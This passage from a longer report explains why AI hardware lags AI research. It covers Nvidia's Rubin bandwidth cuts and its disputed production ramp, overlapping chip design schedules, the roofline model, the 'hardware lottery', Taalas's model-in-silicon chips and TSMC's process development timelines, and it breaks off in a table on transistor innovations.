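Rubin brought in nearly $20 billion in the quarter to 25 October 2026, its first with production shipments. Nvidia had forecast about that much, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia's next-gen RTX 60 GPUs might not be released until 2028*. Rubin's sales were about 19% of the $107.6 billion in data centre revenue that Nvidia reported for the quarter, so most of the revenue still came from older chips and other products.

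#### The lowered specifications

Nvidia met its date, but with a slower product than it had advertised. TechRadar's *Nvidia forced to dial back key bandwidth targets on Vera Rubin hardware* reports that the company edited its product pages in early September without an announcement. It cut Rubin's memory bandwidth, the amount of data the processor can exchange with its memory each second, by 13%, from 22 to 19.2 terabytes per second. It also cut the bandwidth of the links between chips by 17%, from 3.6 to 3 terabytes per second. The main rack system's peak arithmetic rate stayed the same.

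The memory figure follows from a simple formula:

memory bandwidth = number of stacks × connections per stack × speed per connection

Rubin has eight stacks of HBM4 memory with 2,048 connections each. ServerNews' *NVIDIA скорректировала характеристики GPU Rubin, снизив пропускную способность HBM4 и NVLink* gives the old speed per connection as about 10.75 gigabits per second and the new one as 9.375. At the new speed, the total bandwidth is 8 × 2,048 × 9.375 = 153,600 gigabits, or 19.2 terabytes, per second. Both speeds exceed the 8 gigabits per second in the HBM4 industry standard, so Nvidia was asking suppliers for unusually fast memory.

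Its targets had also risen during the project, from 13 terabytes per second in March 2025 to 20.5 that September and 22 in January 2026, according to TechRadar. The final 19.2 is 48% above the first target and 2.4 times the bandwidth of a Blackwell chip. Nvidia hasn't explained the cut. TechRadar suggests that the company gave up some speed to deliver on time. SemiAnalysis reported in March that memory makers were struggling to reach 22, which supports that explanation.

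The reduction in memory bandwidth matters most when a model generates text. For each new word or fragment, the chip must read large amounts of stored data, so memory often limits its speed. Work limited entirely by memory would run about 13% slower than on the advertised Rubin. Nvidia's engineers argue that software efficiency matters more than peak bandwidth, and good software could recover some of the difference.

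#### Was the ramp delayed or record-breaking?

In November, Nvidia's finance chief Colette Kress called Rubin's product ramp the fastest in the company's history. Around the same time, the Taiwanese site udn's *後黃仁勳時代 GPU平台推進出現雜音 輝達VR傳延後放量牽動台鏈* cited unnamed industry sources who said that a shortage of HBM4 had delayed Rubin's ramp to high volume from the end of 2026 to the first half of 2027. They also said that servers with the older GB300, a Blackwell product, remained the mainstay. Nvidia hasn't confirmed this.

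The investment bank Nomura also cut its estimate of 2026 supply of Rubin and Rubin Ultra chips by 19%, from 2.02 million to 1.63 million, and expected some racks to slip to early 2027, according to 杨 (2026) in *受零部件缺货影响，野村下调Rubin出货目标19%*, published on the Chinese site DoNews. Such analyst estimates depend on information from suppliers and can change quickly.

The two accounts can both be true, because Nvidia compares Rubin's sales with those of its earlier products, whereas udn and Nomura compare Rubin's volume with an earlier plan. Nvidia is also much bigger than it was two years ago. Blackwell brought in $11 billion in its first large quarter, which ended in January 2025, and that was about 31% of Nvidia's data centre revenue. Rubin's $20 billion is a smaller share, even though it is more money. Rubin could therefore set a revenue record and still reach full volume a few months late. If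 udn is right, Rubin will reach high volume 15 to 20 months after tape-out, which is still considerably faster than Jalapeño.

Older chips can fill part of such a gap. Nomura cut its 2026 forecast for Rubin by 390,000 chips, enough to fill about 5,400 72-chip racks, but cut its forecast for all of Nvidia's 72-chip racks by only 2,000, from 62,000 to 60,000. The rack forecast must include Blackwell, because 60,000 racks would hold over four million chips. *Vera Rubin transition gap eases as ASIC, general servers rescue supply chain* (Lee, 2026) reports that Taiwanese server makers kept their revenue up during the changeover with GB-series systems, machines using Google's and Amazon's chips, and ordinary servers.

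Buyers can't get as many older chips as they want at short notice, though. eTeknix's *New NVIDIA B300 Chip Orders Face Up to 40-Week Delays* relays an unconfirmed report that new orders for the B300, another Blackwell product, take 26 to 40 weeks to arrive.

The next set of sales figures may not settle the dispute, because a weak quarter could result from export rules rather than memory. Diario TI's *NVIDIA suspende envíos de servidores a cuatro países del sudeste asiático* reports that in November Nvidia told its partners to stop shipping servers to four South-East Asian countries while it worked out how to comply with a new US export rule.

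### How three-year projects produce yearly launches

Suppose a company needs 36 months to take a chip from project start to first sales. After six months, architects fix the main decisions, such as how much arithmetic hardware the chip has and how it connects to memory. The company reaches tape-out after 24 months and spends another 12 on fabrication, testing and preparation for sale. It starts a new project every January.

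| Project | Start | Main decisions final | Tape-out | First sales |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | January 2024 | July 2024 | January 2026 | January 2027 |
| B | January 2025 | July 2025 | January 2027 | January 2028 |
| C | January 2026 | July 2026 | January 2028 | January 2029 |
| D | January 2027 | July 2027 | January 2029 | January 2030 |

From 2027, the company launches a new chip every January. It always has three projects under way, so it needs three teams, or at least enough engineers to work on three stages at once.

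Suppose AI researchers invent a new kind of model that needs a different chip layout. If they invent it in June 2026, project C can still take account of it, and a suitable chip goes on sale 31 months later, in January 2029. If they invent it in August 2026, they have just missed C's deadline and have to wait 41 months for project D's chip, in January 2030. The company launches three new chips in the meantime, but it chose the main features of all three before the new model existed.

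In general, the average wait is

average wait = time from final decisions to first sales + half the cadence

Here that gives 30 + 6 = 36 months. Launching every six months would reduce the total only to 30 + 3 = 33 months, and the company would need six projects under way instead of three. Halving the time from final decisions to first sales would help far more, reducing the total to 15 + 6 = 21 months.

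In this example, the design decisions behind each chip are 30 months old when it goes on sale. If the ramp takes another six months to a year, they are three to three and a half years old when the chip becomes common.

The example is too rigid in one respect, because companies can change some features late. Nvidia raised Rubin's memory speed targets after announcing the chip, then lowered them after tape-out. It could do this because memory speed depends partly on what suppliers can deliver and how fast the company decides to run the connections. Changing the layout of the arithmetic units at that point would have meant redesigning the chip.

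OpenAI's projects overlap in the same way. In August 2026, before it had deployed Jalapeño at scale, it described the second generation as "deep in development" and said the third was taking shape. OpenAI expects each generation to benefit from what it learns. It might still be able to use lessons from the first lab tests in the second chip. But it won't have much experience of running thousands of Jalapeños until 2027, and major changes based on that experience may have to wait for the third.

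Yearly launches might also speed up development by putting pressure on suppliers. Unnamed industry sources cited by udn say that suppliers of materials such as circuit-board laminates used to go through a major change about every three years, and that Nvidia's demands have cut that to about a year and a half, though these figures are loose.

When computing power is as scarce as it is now, new chips add to the installed base for years before they replace much of it. Nvidia first sold Hopper, the generation before Blackwell, between August and October 2022. Four years later, it still shipped $2.4 billion of Hopper products to China in a single quarter. Observer reports that some customers renewing their rentals of Hopper chips agreed to pay up to twice the original rate.

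### Has Nvidia kept to its roadmap?

Nvidia has generally shipped something by the promised date. When it missed a target, the problem was usually volume, performance or the equipment around the chip.

Nvidia announced Hopper, the most straightforward case, in March 2022 and promised chips from the third quarter of that year. In its summary of Nvidia's earnings call, the AI software company VectorShift counts August to October 2025 as Hopper's 13th quarter, which puts the first sales in August to October 2022.

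Nvidia's Blackwell chip had a manufacturing problem, and its production ramp slipped by about one quarter. Nvidia announced the chip in March 2024 for release later that year, and in May told investors that shipments would start in the quarter ending in July and ramp up in the next one. In August, it disclosed that it had changed one of the chip's masks to improve the yield, the share of chips that come out usable, and moved the production ramp to the quarter starting in November. Nvidia said it hadn't needed to change how the chip functioned.

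Nvidia plans Rubin Ultra for 2027, but the uncertainty is mostly about its rack. Nvidia designed a new rack, Kyber, to connect 144 of its chips, twice as many as the current Oberon rack. In July 2026, three months after Nvidia showed Kyber on stage, SemiAnalysis reported that it would slip by more than 12 months to 2028, according to The News International's *Nvidia's next-generation AI servers reportedly delayed until 2028* (2026). The reported cause was the midplane, a large circuit board that connects the rack's parts and that suppliers found very hard to make. James (2026), in *Nvidia's Kyber rack for Rubin Ultra reportedly delayed to 2028*, adds that Nvidia reportedly dropped a temporary solution after customers objected.

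Nvidia denied the delay and said its roadmap hadn't changed (TechNews, *SemiAnalysis 再爆 Kyber 延後，輝達否認*, 2026). A week later, chief executive Jensen Huang promised "giant amounts" of Rubin systems but didn't address the reports about Kyber (Shilov, *Nvidia's Huang vows to deliver 'giant amounts' of Vera Rubin*, 2026). The suppliers quoted in *Rumored Kyber delay seen to have limited impact* (Tu, 2026) thought a delay was unlikely to alter the chip roadmap. Nvidia could perhaps sell Rubin Ultra in Oberon racks in 2027, in which case the chip would be on time even if Kyber were late. But customers would then get smaller groups of closely connected chips, which matters for very large models.

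Rubin Ultra's memory may also change. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia reportedly testing lower memory configs of Rubin Ultra* describes reports of test versions with as little as 192 gigabytes, less than the 288 on the ordinary Rubin, and with HBM4 instead of a newer type. Li (2026), in *Nvidia tests leaner Rubin Ultra memory designs*, notes that buyers might then need more chips to run a large model. Nvidia may not choose any of these versions, but a 2027 specification is evidently hard to guarantee in 2026.

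| Platform | Announced date | What has happened |
|---|---|---|
| Hopper | Third quarter of 2022 | First sales in August to October 2022 |
| Blackwell | Later in 2024, with a ramp from about August | Nvidia changed a mask and moved the ramp to November 2024 to January 2025, when sales reached $11 billion |
| Rubin | 2026, later narrowed to the second half | First production shipments in August to October 2026, with lower memory and link bandwidth; unconfirmed reports put high volume in the first half of 2027 |
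| Rubin Ultra | 2027 | Not yet due; SemiAnalysis reports that its Kyber rack has slipped to 2028, which Nvidia denies |
| Feynman | 2028 | Not yet due |

This table leaves out products that Nvidia has postponed or redesigned. In 2025, the company announced Rubin CPX, a chip for processing long prompts, but didn't mention it at its main 2026 conference. Hardwareluxx's *Mit HBM4 anstatt GDDR7* reports analyst Ming-Chi Kuo's claim that CPX will now arrive in early 2027 with a different type of memory, which would probably require a new chip design. Nvidia also doesn't expect its version of Rubin for scientific simulation until 2028. Chips of the same generation can therefore reach different customers years apart.

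Three shipped platforms are a small sample, and a promise to ship in the second half of a year is fairly easy to keep. A forecaster can give some weight to Nvidia's dates for first shipments, but should allow another few months to a year for shipments to reach high volume and expect some specifications to change.

### The six- and nine-month claims of Meta and Tesla

In March 2026, Meta promised a much faster pace. It announced four generations of its MTIA chips and said it would release a new one about every six months. The first, MTIA 300, was already in use for ranking and recommending content, and Meta planned to deploy the others through 2027. Meta reuses blocks and rack designs from one chip to the next, so each one takes less work than designing a chip from scratch.

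Shan and colleagues name Meta and Microsoft as companies whose AI chip programmes have yet to succeed despite starting long before OpenAI's. Meta does run its own chips for recommendations, so the criticism best fits large language models, where Meta still relies heavily on other companies' chips. Its six-month plan is too recent to judge, since two of the four chips aren't due in large numbers until 2027.

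Tesla's record is further from its ambition. In January 2026, its chief executive, Elon Musk, said the company was aiming for a nine-month design cycle for its AI chips, but its chip generations are about four years apart. Tesla put its first self-designed driving computer into cars in 2019 and the next generation in 2023. In late 2025, Musk said the following chip, AI5, wouldn't reach high volume until 2027.

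Musk's "design cycle" could mean design time or cadence. If he meant design time, the figure resembles OpenAI's nine months and leaves out everything after tape-out. If he meant cadence, Tesla could achieve it with overlapping projects while each chip still took three years. On the schedule in the worked example, a nine-month cadence would need four projects under way at once and would cut the average wait for a new idea only from 36 months to 34.5.

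## What does it cost to design chips for AI models that do not exist yet?

In the schedule above, architects fix a chip's main features 30 months before it goes on sale. The chip then stays in service for years, while AI developers keep replacing their models. As Chen and colleagues put it, designers "must anticipate workloads that have yet to emerge". A wrong guess leaves part of the silicon idle, though it rarely makes the chip useless.

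The ratio of arithmetic to memory bandwidth, the number formats and the network between chips are the hardest guesses to correct later. They also compete for space. On Google's second TPU, memory took up 44% of the silicon, arithmetic 39% and outside connections 15%, so more of one would have meant less of another. Yazdanbakhsh (2025), in *Beyond Moore's Law*, warns that hardware built for the transformers of 2020 may soon be out of date if newer models handle longer texts or use new forms of attention. (The transformer is the design behind nearly all large language models, and attention is the step in which it compares each piece of text with the others.)

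### The roofline model

Engineers use a simple formula, the roofline model, to estimate how much of a chip a given task can use:

attainable speed = the lesser of (peak arithmetic) and (memory bandwidth × operations per byte)

"Operations per byte" is the number of calculations the chip does for each byte it fetches from memory. If the number is low, the arithmetic units spend most of their time waiting for data.

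Google's seventh-generation TPU can do about 2,300 trillion 16-bit operations per second and fetch 7.37 trillion bytes per second. A task must therefore do at least 312 operations for each byte it fetches to keep the arithmetic units busy.

Suppose the chip runs a model with 70 billion weights, the numbers a model learns in training, at two bytes each. To generate one token (a word or part of a word), the chip has to fetch all 140 gigabytes of weights and do one multiplication and one addition with each weight, which works out to one operation per byte. If it serves several users together in a batch, it can fetch each weight once and use it for all of them. It can also process all the tokens of a prompt together, because it already has the whole text.

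| Task, counting only the weights | Operations per byte | Attainable speed (trillion operations per second) | Share of peak |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generating text for 1 user | 1 | 7.4 | 0.3% |
| Generating text for 32 users | 32 | 236 | 10% |
| Generating text for 312 users | 312 | 2,300 | 100% |
| Processing a prompt of 2,000 tokens | 2,000 | 2,300 | 100% |

Large batches are harder to achieve than the table suggests. The chip must also store intermediate results for each user's text, called the KV cache, which users can't share. For a model of this size and a text of 8,000 tokens, 2.6 gigabytes per user is plausible. The TPU has 192 gigabytes of memory, so about 20 users fit alongside the weights. It then fetches 192 gigabytes to do 2,800 billion operations, or about 15 operations per byte, which is less than 5% of peak. Spreading the model over several chips makes room for more users, but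 even with unlimited users the ratio would reach only 140 billion operations ÷ 2.6 gigabytes = 54 operations per byte, or 17% of peak.

Measurements on real GPUs show the same trade-off. In one configuration tested in SemiAnalysis' *ultra high interactivity on nvidia*, raising the speed for each user from about 25 to 260 tokens per second cut each GPU's total output from about 5,900 to 200 tokens per second. Dividing total output by speed per user gives about 236 users per GPU at the slow setting and fewer than one at the fast setting.

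To see what a wrong guess about future models could cost, suppose a designer can choose between two chips with the same price. Chip B can do half as much arithmetic per second as chip A but has twice the memory bandwidth. With today's models, A would take one hour to process a day's prompts and one hour to generate the text. B would take two hours for the prompts and half an hour for the text, so A is better, at 2 hours against 2.5. But by the time the chip ships, new models generate long reasoning before they answer, which quadruples the amount of text. A now needs 1 + 4 = 5 hours and B needs 2 + 2 = 4. A company that had bought $10 billion worth of A would have to spend another $2.5 billion on A to match the output of $10 billion worth of B.

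### How long new ideas took to reach silicon

Google researchers published the transformer in June 2017. Nvidia's H100, its first chip with a "Transformer Engine", went on sale just over five years later, between August and October 2022.

Chip development probably accounts for only about half of that time. If Nvidia fixed the H100's main features 30 months before first sales, it did so in early 2020. Before then, it had to decide whether transformers were worth designing for, and in 2017 they were a new method for translating text. Meanwhile, people used transformers on existing chips. The inventors trained the first transformer on Nvidia's P100, a chip from 2016, and OpenAI trained GPT-3 on the V100, which Nvidia had announced a month before the transformer paper came out. Transformers consist mostly of matrix multiplication, which those chips already did well.

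Neural networks other than transformers can also use the Transformer Engine. It combines circuits for 8-bit arithmetic with software that selects 8-bit precision for the layers where that is enough and 16-bit precision for the rest.

Number formats have changed in a similar way. A format with fewer bits needs less memory and a smaller multiplier, but it can represent fewer values. Four bits allow only 16 values, so the newest formats give each small block of numbers a shared scaling factor.

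| Format | Early research | First major AI chip | Prominent use |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8-bit integers, for running models | 2011, Google researchers working on speech recognition | Google's first TPU, 2015 | Google's own services, from 2015 |
| 8-bit floating point, for training | 2018, IBM | Nvidia's H100, 2022 | DeepSeek-V3, December 2024 |
| 4-bit floating point | 2020, IBM | Nvidia's Blackwell, 2024 | OpenAI's gpt-oss models, August 2025 |

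Each format took about four years to get from research to a product, and the two floating-point formats took another year or two to reach a well-known model. Nvidia also added support for 4-bit integers too early. Its Turing chips of 2018 could multiply them, but the company left that feature out of the H100, soon before developers began compressing language models to 4 bits on a large scale.

They could do this on chips without 4-bit circuits. The software stores each weight in 4 bits and expands it to 16 just before the multiplication. In the roofline example, this cuts the weights from 140 gigabytes to 35 and raises the operations per byte from one to four, so text generation for a single user could run up to four times faster on an old chip. Only tasks limited by arithmetic, such as training and processing long prompts, needed new chips to benefit from 4-bit numbers.

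### What Google learned from its TPUs

Google's first TPU had far too little memory bandwidth for its arithmetic. It could do 92 trillion operations per second but fetch 34 billion bytes per second, so a program had to do about 2,700 operations for each byte fetched to use the chip fully. When Jouppi and colleagues analysed the chip in 2017, memory bandwidth limited four of the six applications they tested. They calculated that the faster memory used on graphics cards would have tripled the chip's speed. Google gave the second TPU high-bandwidth memory, at 600 billion bytes per second.

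The balance has since shifted back towards arithmetic. From the second TPU generation to the seventh, peak arithmetic grew 50-fold and memory bandwidth only 12-fold, so the number of operations a program must perform per byte moved from memory to run at full speed rose from 77 to 312. Arithmetic is easier to scale than memory, so the ratio on a finished chip partly reflects what manufacturers could supply.

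Google's workloads changed even more than its chips. In July 2016, recurrent networks, which process text one step at a time, took up 29% of the TPU capacity in use, and transformers didn't exist. By October 2022, transformers took up 57% and recurrent networks 2%. The 2016 figure covers chips that ran finished models and the 2022 figures cover chips that trained them, so they aren't strictly comparable, but that difference alone is unlikely to explain such a large shift.

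In 2021, Jouppi and colleagues drew ten lessons from Google's first three TPU generations. One was that some applications needed floating-point arithmetic even to run finished models, which the integer-only first TPU couldn't provide. Another was that Google's models grew by about 1.5 times a year in both memory and computation. At that rate, a model would be about 2.8 times as large when a chip went on sale as when architects fixed the chip's design 30 months earlier, and over nine times as large after the chip had been in service for three years. Designers therefore have to include memory that today's models don't need.

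### The hardware lottery

Chip designers try to follow AI researchers, but Sara Hooker, then at Google, argued in her 2020 essay *The Hardware Lottery* that hardware also influences research. An idea can win because it suits the available hardware and software, even if it isn't better than its rivals. Her main historical example is neural networks. Researchers knew how to train them by the 1980s, but deep networks took off only around 2012, when researchers ran them on GPUs, chips developed for video games. Her modern example is the capsule network, a design for recognising images that ran poorly on existing AI chips.

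Hooker worries that specialised chips make it "increasingly costly to stray off of the beaten path". For example, if transformers use 40% of a chip's peak and a new kind of model uses only 10%, the new model must do the same job with a quarter of the operations to run as fast. Few researchers can show such an advantage in a first experiment, and chip companies are unlikely to design for a method that nobody uses yet. Yazdanbakhsh suggests that text diffusion, which refines a whole passage at once instead of writing it token by token, might lose out in this way.

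The argument is hard to test, because nobody can observe how the losing ideas would have done on hardware made for them. Capsule networks might have failed anyway. A method's fit with the hardware isn't always luck, either. By the Stanford engineer Mark Horowitz's estimates, fetching data from memory outside the chip takes at least 13,000 times as much energy as a 32-bit addition. Any electronic chip would therefore favour methods that do a lot of arithmetic on each piece of data, as transformers do in training.

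Yazdanbakhsh adds that the lottery can also speed up research by concentrating effort on methods that already run well. Researchers can also adapt an unusual idea to the chips they have. Mamba, an alternative to the transformer, keeps a running summary of the text instead of comparing every token with every other. Its inventors, Albert Gu and Tri Dao, reformulated it in 2024 so that most of its computation was matrix multiplication, and it ran several times faster on the same GPUs. Hooker could fairly reply that the idea had to change to suit the chip, but Mamba suggests that the lottery makes new ideas harder to pursue without usually ruling them out.

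### Ways to limit the loss

| Approach | Time to adapt to a new model | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| A programmable chip | Up to a few months of software work | Lower efficiency on every model |
| New software for an existing chip | Months, sometimes years | It can't exceed the chip's peak |
| Designing model and chip together | Months for the model, years for the chip | A large commitment to one plan |
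| One model fixed in the wiring | About two months in the factory | The chip can't switch to another model |

Yazdanbakhsh recommends programmable chips even if they are modestly less efficient, such as chips with fixed circuits for common operations and a flexible engine for everything else. OpenAI made a similar choice with Jalapeño, which it calls "balanced and fungible".

Buyers can also hedge by using one kind of chip to process prompts and another to generate text. They can then choose the ratio of the two when they order, years after the architects of a single chip would have had to fix the balance. Nvidia seems to be preparing for this. Besides planning a chip for long prompts, it has since December 2025 licensed technology from Groq, which makes chips for fast text generation, according to heise online's *AI inference cast in silicon*.

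Better software can recover much of a chip's wasted capacity. The best-known example is FlashAttention, which Tri Dao and colleagues released in 2022. For a text of 8,000 tokens, attention produces 64 million scores, or 128 megabytes at two bytes each, and a model repeats this many times in every layer. Earlier programs wrote all the scores to main memory and read them back. FlashAttention processes the scores in blocks small enough for the chip's fast internal memory and keeps running totals, so it never has to store the full set. It produces the same answer, and Dao and colleagues used it to train the language model GPT-2 up to three times faster.

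The first version of FlashAttention ran on the A100, a chip Nvidia had launched two years earlier. On the A100's successor, the H100, the second version used only about 35% of the chip's peak performance. A third version reached 75% in July 2024, almost two years after the H100 went on sale. Software can therefore lag hardware too, and some of the software gains between chip generations come from learning to use the most recent chip properly.

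In co-design, the same company or team plans the model and the chip together. This reduces the guesswork because model developers can prepare for a chip's features years before it arrives. Yazdanbakhsh describes two supercomputer projects, the CDC 8600 and STAR, that relied too heavily on circuits for processing long lists of numbers and neglected ordinary calculations. Seymour Cray then balanced the two kinds of calculation in the Cray-1, which was a commercial success. Anton, a machine built in 2008 only to simulate molecules, was 500 times faster at that job than the ordinary hardware of its day. But language models change every few months, unlike the physics of molecules.

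OpenAI reports that its Jalapeño chip does 1.5 to 1.9 times as much work per watt as Nvidia's Blackwell systems at peak throughput. It reports 2.1 to 4.1 times the performance when users want very fast responses, where the roofline model predicts GPUs waste the most. These are the company's own tests, and Blackwell is no longer Nvidia's newest generation. The three models tested were public and not designed for Jalapeño. OpenAI says the advantage was larger on its own models but gives no figures, so the tests don't show how much of the advantage came from designing the model and chip together.

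### Chips with one model fixed in the wiring

Taalas, a Toronto start-up founded in 2023, waits until a model is finished and then builds it into a chip, so it doesn't have to guess what future models will need. The Next Platform's *Taalas Etches AI Models Onto Transistors To Rocket Boost Inference* (2026) explains that the chip stores the weights in mask ROM, a memory whose contents the factory sets permanently through the wiring. The company's founder, Ljubisa Bajic, says a single transistor can store a 4-bit weight and multiply by it. The chip never fetches weights from outside, which removes the main bottleneck in the roofline example. Rewritable memory on the same chip holds the KV cache.

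The first chip, HC1, runs Meta's Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from 2024. In *The path to ubiquitous AI*, Bajic claims 17,000 tokens per second for each user, and heise online measured almost 16,000. A chip that kept the model's weights in ordinary memory, even at 3 bits each, would have to fetch 3 gigabytes for every token. At 17,000 tokens per second, that is 51 terabytes per second, more than twice the memory bandwidth of Nvidia's Rubin.

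Cherney reports for Reuters that Taalas changes only two metal layers, out of roughly 100 layers in the chip, from one model to the next, so the factory can make the rest of the chip in advance. Each new model needs new masks only for those two layers, and TSMC finishes the chip in about two months, compared with roughly six months to fabricate a Blackwell. Chip companies use the same approach when they store half-finished wafers for a minor respin. Two layers would take only a few days at normal factory speeds, so most of the two months presumably goes to masks, any remaining layers, packaging and testing.

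In return, the buyer gives up the ability to change models. *AMD купила разработчика ИИ-чипов Taalas* (2026) notes that no software update can replace the built-in model. Users can still adjust how much text the model handles at once and add low-rank adapters, small sets of extra weights that tune its behaviour. Chip size also limits the model. HC1 is almost as large as a single chip can be and holds 8 billion weights. Taalas expects 20 billion in the next generation, which means a model with a trillion weights would need 50 chips. Each would hold a different part of the model, so it would presumably need its own pair of masks.

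Taalas also had to make guesses, because the other 98 or so layers take as long to design as any chip. It launched HC1 two and a half years after its founding. When Taalas began, the industry hadn't agreed on low-precision formats, so the company chose its own 3-bit format, and Bajic acknowledges that this made the model's answers worse. The second generation will use standard 4-bit numbers.

Whether such a chip pays off depends mainly on how long people keep using the model. Suppose a programmable chip is used for five years, and a model stays in demand for a year after its weights are final. A hard-wired chip misses the first two months of that year, so it is used for ten months, a sixth as long as the programmable chip. It therefore has to provide the same computing power for less than a sixth of the hardware cost. Bajic claims that HC1 costs 20 times less to build than current systems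 of the same kind, which would be more than enough. But if the model stays in demand for only four months, the chip is used for two and would have to be 30 times cheaper.

The Next Platform argues that major model releases are getting further apart and that users grow attached to particular models, while Yazdanbakhsh describes models that change every few months or even weeks. Both could be right about different customers. A company that sorts millions of documents a day may be happy with an old model, but a company that sells access to the best model can't keep offering an old one.

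AMD completed its purchase of Taalas on 17 November 2026 for about $2.9 billion, of which up to $1.4 billion depends on conditions (박, 2026, *AMD, 3조8000억원 규모 탈라스 인수 완료…AI 추론 공략*). When it agreed the deal in August, AMD (2026) said it would combine Taalas's technology with its own programmable GPUs. It hasn't yet announced which products will use the technology or when they will go on sale.

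## Why do new manufacturing processes and factories take longer still?

Most of the chip projects described so far relied on a process that TSMC already had in production or nearly ready. Developing a new process takes longer than designing a chip for it. In TSMC's *Q2 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026), chief executive C.C. Wei said a process such as A14 takes five to seven years, including the factories and the ramp to high volume. TSMC plans to start volume production of A14 in 2028, so its engineers probably began work between 2021 and 2023.

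### How engineers develop a process node

Engineers begin with single transistors, varying the shape and materials and measuring how much current flows when the transistor is on and how much leaks when it is off. Next, they make test chips, which usually contain large blocks of a simple memory called SRAM. SRAM repeats one small circuit millions of times, so engineers can see which copies failed and look for the cause. In July 2026, TSMC reported that its A14 test chips had reached close to 90% yield on a 256-megabit SRAM and close to 90% "device performance", presumably measured against the target.

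Meanwhile, other engineers write the design rules, which include limits such as the narrowest wire and the smallest gap the factory can print on each layer. Customers receive these rules in the design kit, along with models of how the transistors behave. They get early versions of the kit while the process is still changing.

Trial production, which the industry calls risk production, comes next. The factory makes customers' first chips before the process has passed all its tests, and the customers accept that some may be unusable. TSMC has scheduled risk production of its A14 process for 2027.

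Engineers then have to raise the yield. In the simplest model, defects land on the wafer at random, and

yield = e^(−chip area × defects per unit of area)

With 0.5 defects per square centimetre, a phone processor of 1 square centimetre has a yield of 61%, and an AI chip of 8 square centimetres has a yield of 2%. With 0.1 defects per square centimetre, the yields are 90% and 45%. Companies can switch off faulty parts of a large chip and sell the rest, so real yields are higher than these calculated ones. Phone chips usually move to a new process before large AI chips do because defects reduce their yield less.

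This work is slow because a complete experiment requires sending a wafer through the whole factory. If that takes 10 to 16 weeks, as estimated earlier for 5nm, engineers get only three to five full rounds a year. To save time, they run many experiments in parallel and test short sequences of steps separately. But some faults come from an early step interacting with a late one, and those appear only on a finished wafer.

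Even after volume production begins, a new process takes years to become the main one. TSMC's N2 process entered high-volume manufacturing in the fourth quarter of 2025, according to the company's *Q1 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026). Focus Taiwan's *TSMC raises 2026 sales growth forecast to 44%, leaves capex unchanged* (2026) reports that N2 brought in 3% of wafer revenue in the second quarter of 2026 and 8% of sales in the third. The older N3 process became TSMC's largest source of revenue only in the third quarter of 2026, almost four years after its volume production began.

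### Why chip design and process development overlap

If chip designers waited until A14 was in volume production in 2028 to start a project, their chips would go on sale in 2031, assuming the earlier example's 36 months from project start to first sales. To avoid this delay, they start designing with preliminary design rules. TSMC said in July 2026 that customers were already taping out A14 designs, ahead of schedule, although some of these may be test chips rather than products.

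The drawback is that the rules and models can change during the project. If the finished transistors are slower than the models predicted, circuits that met their timing targets may now miss them. Chip designers also need new tools, new ready-made circuit blocks and new methods to benefit from TSMC's A14 process, according to Tom's Hardware's *TSMC unveils process technology roadmap through 2029*. The follow-up process, A13, can use A14 designs and reduces their area by over 6%.

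When a process is late, its customers can wait, redesign their chips for an older process or go to another manufacturer. Intel, which designs and manufactures its own processors, has done all three. Its 10nm process arrived about three years late. In 2021, Intel released a desktop processor whose core it had designed for 10nm and then reworked for its older 14nm process, which made the core larger and less efficient. In 2024, it cancelled its 20A process and turned to outside manufacturers for the processors it had planned to make on it.

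Changing manufacturers is also slow. Wei told investors that a customer needs about five years to learn a new partner's technology, try it on test chips, prepare capacity and ramp up production. He was answering a question about competitors, so he had a reason to stress the difficulty.

TSMC's A16 process may be running late. A16 moves the wires that supply power to the back of the wafer, which leaves more room for signals on the front. Shilov's *TSMC begins quietly volume production of 2nm class chips* reports that TSMC was still promising volume production in the second half of 2026. Semiconductor Engineering's *TSMC Tech Symposium 2026 by the numbers* (2026) reports that TSMC's roadmap showed 2027 by April 2026. But *台積電法說四大焦點 穩定軍心* (周, 2026) reports that A16 will be ready for production in 2026 and that when high-volume production starts depends on customers' products. If so, TSMC may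 have finished the process on time, but no customer needs it in quantity yet.

### How much one new process adds

| TSMC process | Compared with | Speed at the same power | Power at the same speed | Density | Volume production |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| N2 | N3E | 10–15% higher | 25–30% lower | 1.15 times | Fourth quarter of 2025 |
| A16 | N2P, an improved N2 | 8–10% higher | 15–20% lower | 1.07–1.10 times | 2027, earlier the second half of 2026 |
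| A14 | N2 | 10–15% higher | 25–30% lower | Close to 1.2 times | 2028 |
| N2U | N2P | 3–4% higher | 8–10% lower | 1.02–1.03 times | 2028 |

These are TSMC's own claims. The figures for N2 and A16 come from Tom's Hardware's *TSMC's 2nm N2 process node enters production this year* (2025). The speed and power columns are alternatives, so a designer can choose the higher speed, the lower power or some of each.

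TSMC's competitors claim similar gains. Intel says its 18A process, which went into volume production around the end of 2025, offers up to 15% more performance per watt and 30% more density than Intel 3. Samsung began mass production of SF2, its first 2nm process, at about the same time. In 2023, it promised that SF2 would be 12% faster or 25% more power-efficient than its SF3 process, with a 5% smaller area. Samsung plans to move the power wires to the back of the wafer in a later version, SF2Z, in 2027. Each company measures against its own previous process, so these figures don't show whose process is best.

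For AI data centres, which are often short of electricity, the power column matters most. A chip that uses 25% to 30% less power for the same work does 1.33 to 1.43 times as much work per watt. N2 arrived three years after N3, so the gain is about 10% to 13% a year. Epoch AI finds that leading AI chips have become roughly 40% more energy-efficient each year, which compounds to 2.7 times over three years. The new process accounts for a modest part of that improvement, and the rest has to come from chip design, less precise arithmetic and other changes.

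Density growth has slowed even more. After three years, N2 fits 1.15 times as many transistors in the same area, whereas doubling every two years, the pace usually associated with Moore's law, would have brought 2.8 times as many. If A14 is a year late, forecasters should therefore expect AI chips that year to be somewhat worse than they would have been, but still to improve.

### From first demonstration to volume production

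Most new processes refine a transistor that the industry already uses. Occasionally, refinement stops working and manufacturers have to adopt something that researchers first demonstrated in a laboratory long before.

A transistor is a switch in which the voltage on a gate controls whether current can flow through a channel. As channels became shorter, more current leaked through them when the switch was off. Current also leaked through the insulating layer under the gate, because that layer had become only a few atoms thick. High-k metal gate technology replaced the insulator with a material such as hafnium oxide, which can be thicker and still have the same electrical effect. In FinFETs, the channel stands up like a fin, so the gate covers three of its sides. In gate-all-around transistors, the gate surrounds the channel completely.

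| Change | First research demonstration | First volume production | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| High-k metal gate | About 1999, transistors with zirconium or hafnium oxide | 2007, Intel's 45nm process | 8 years |
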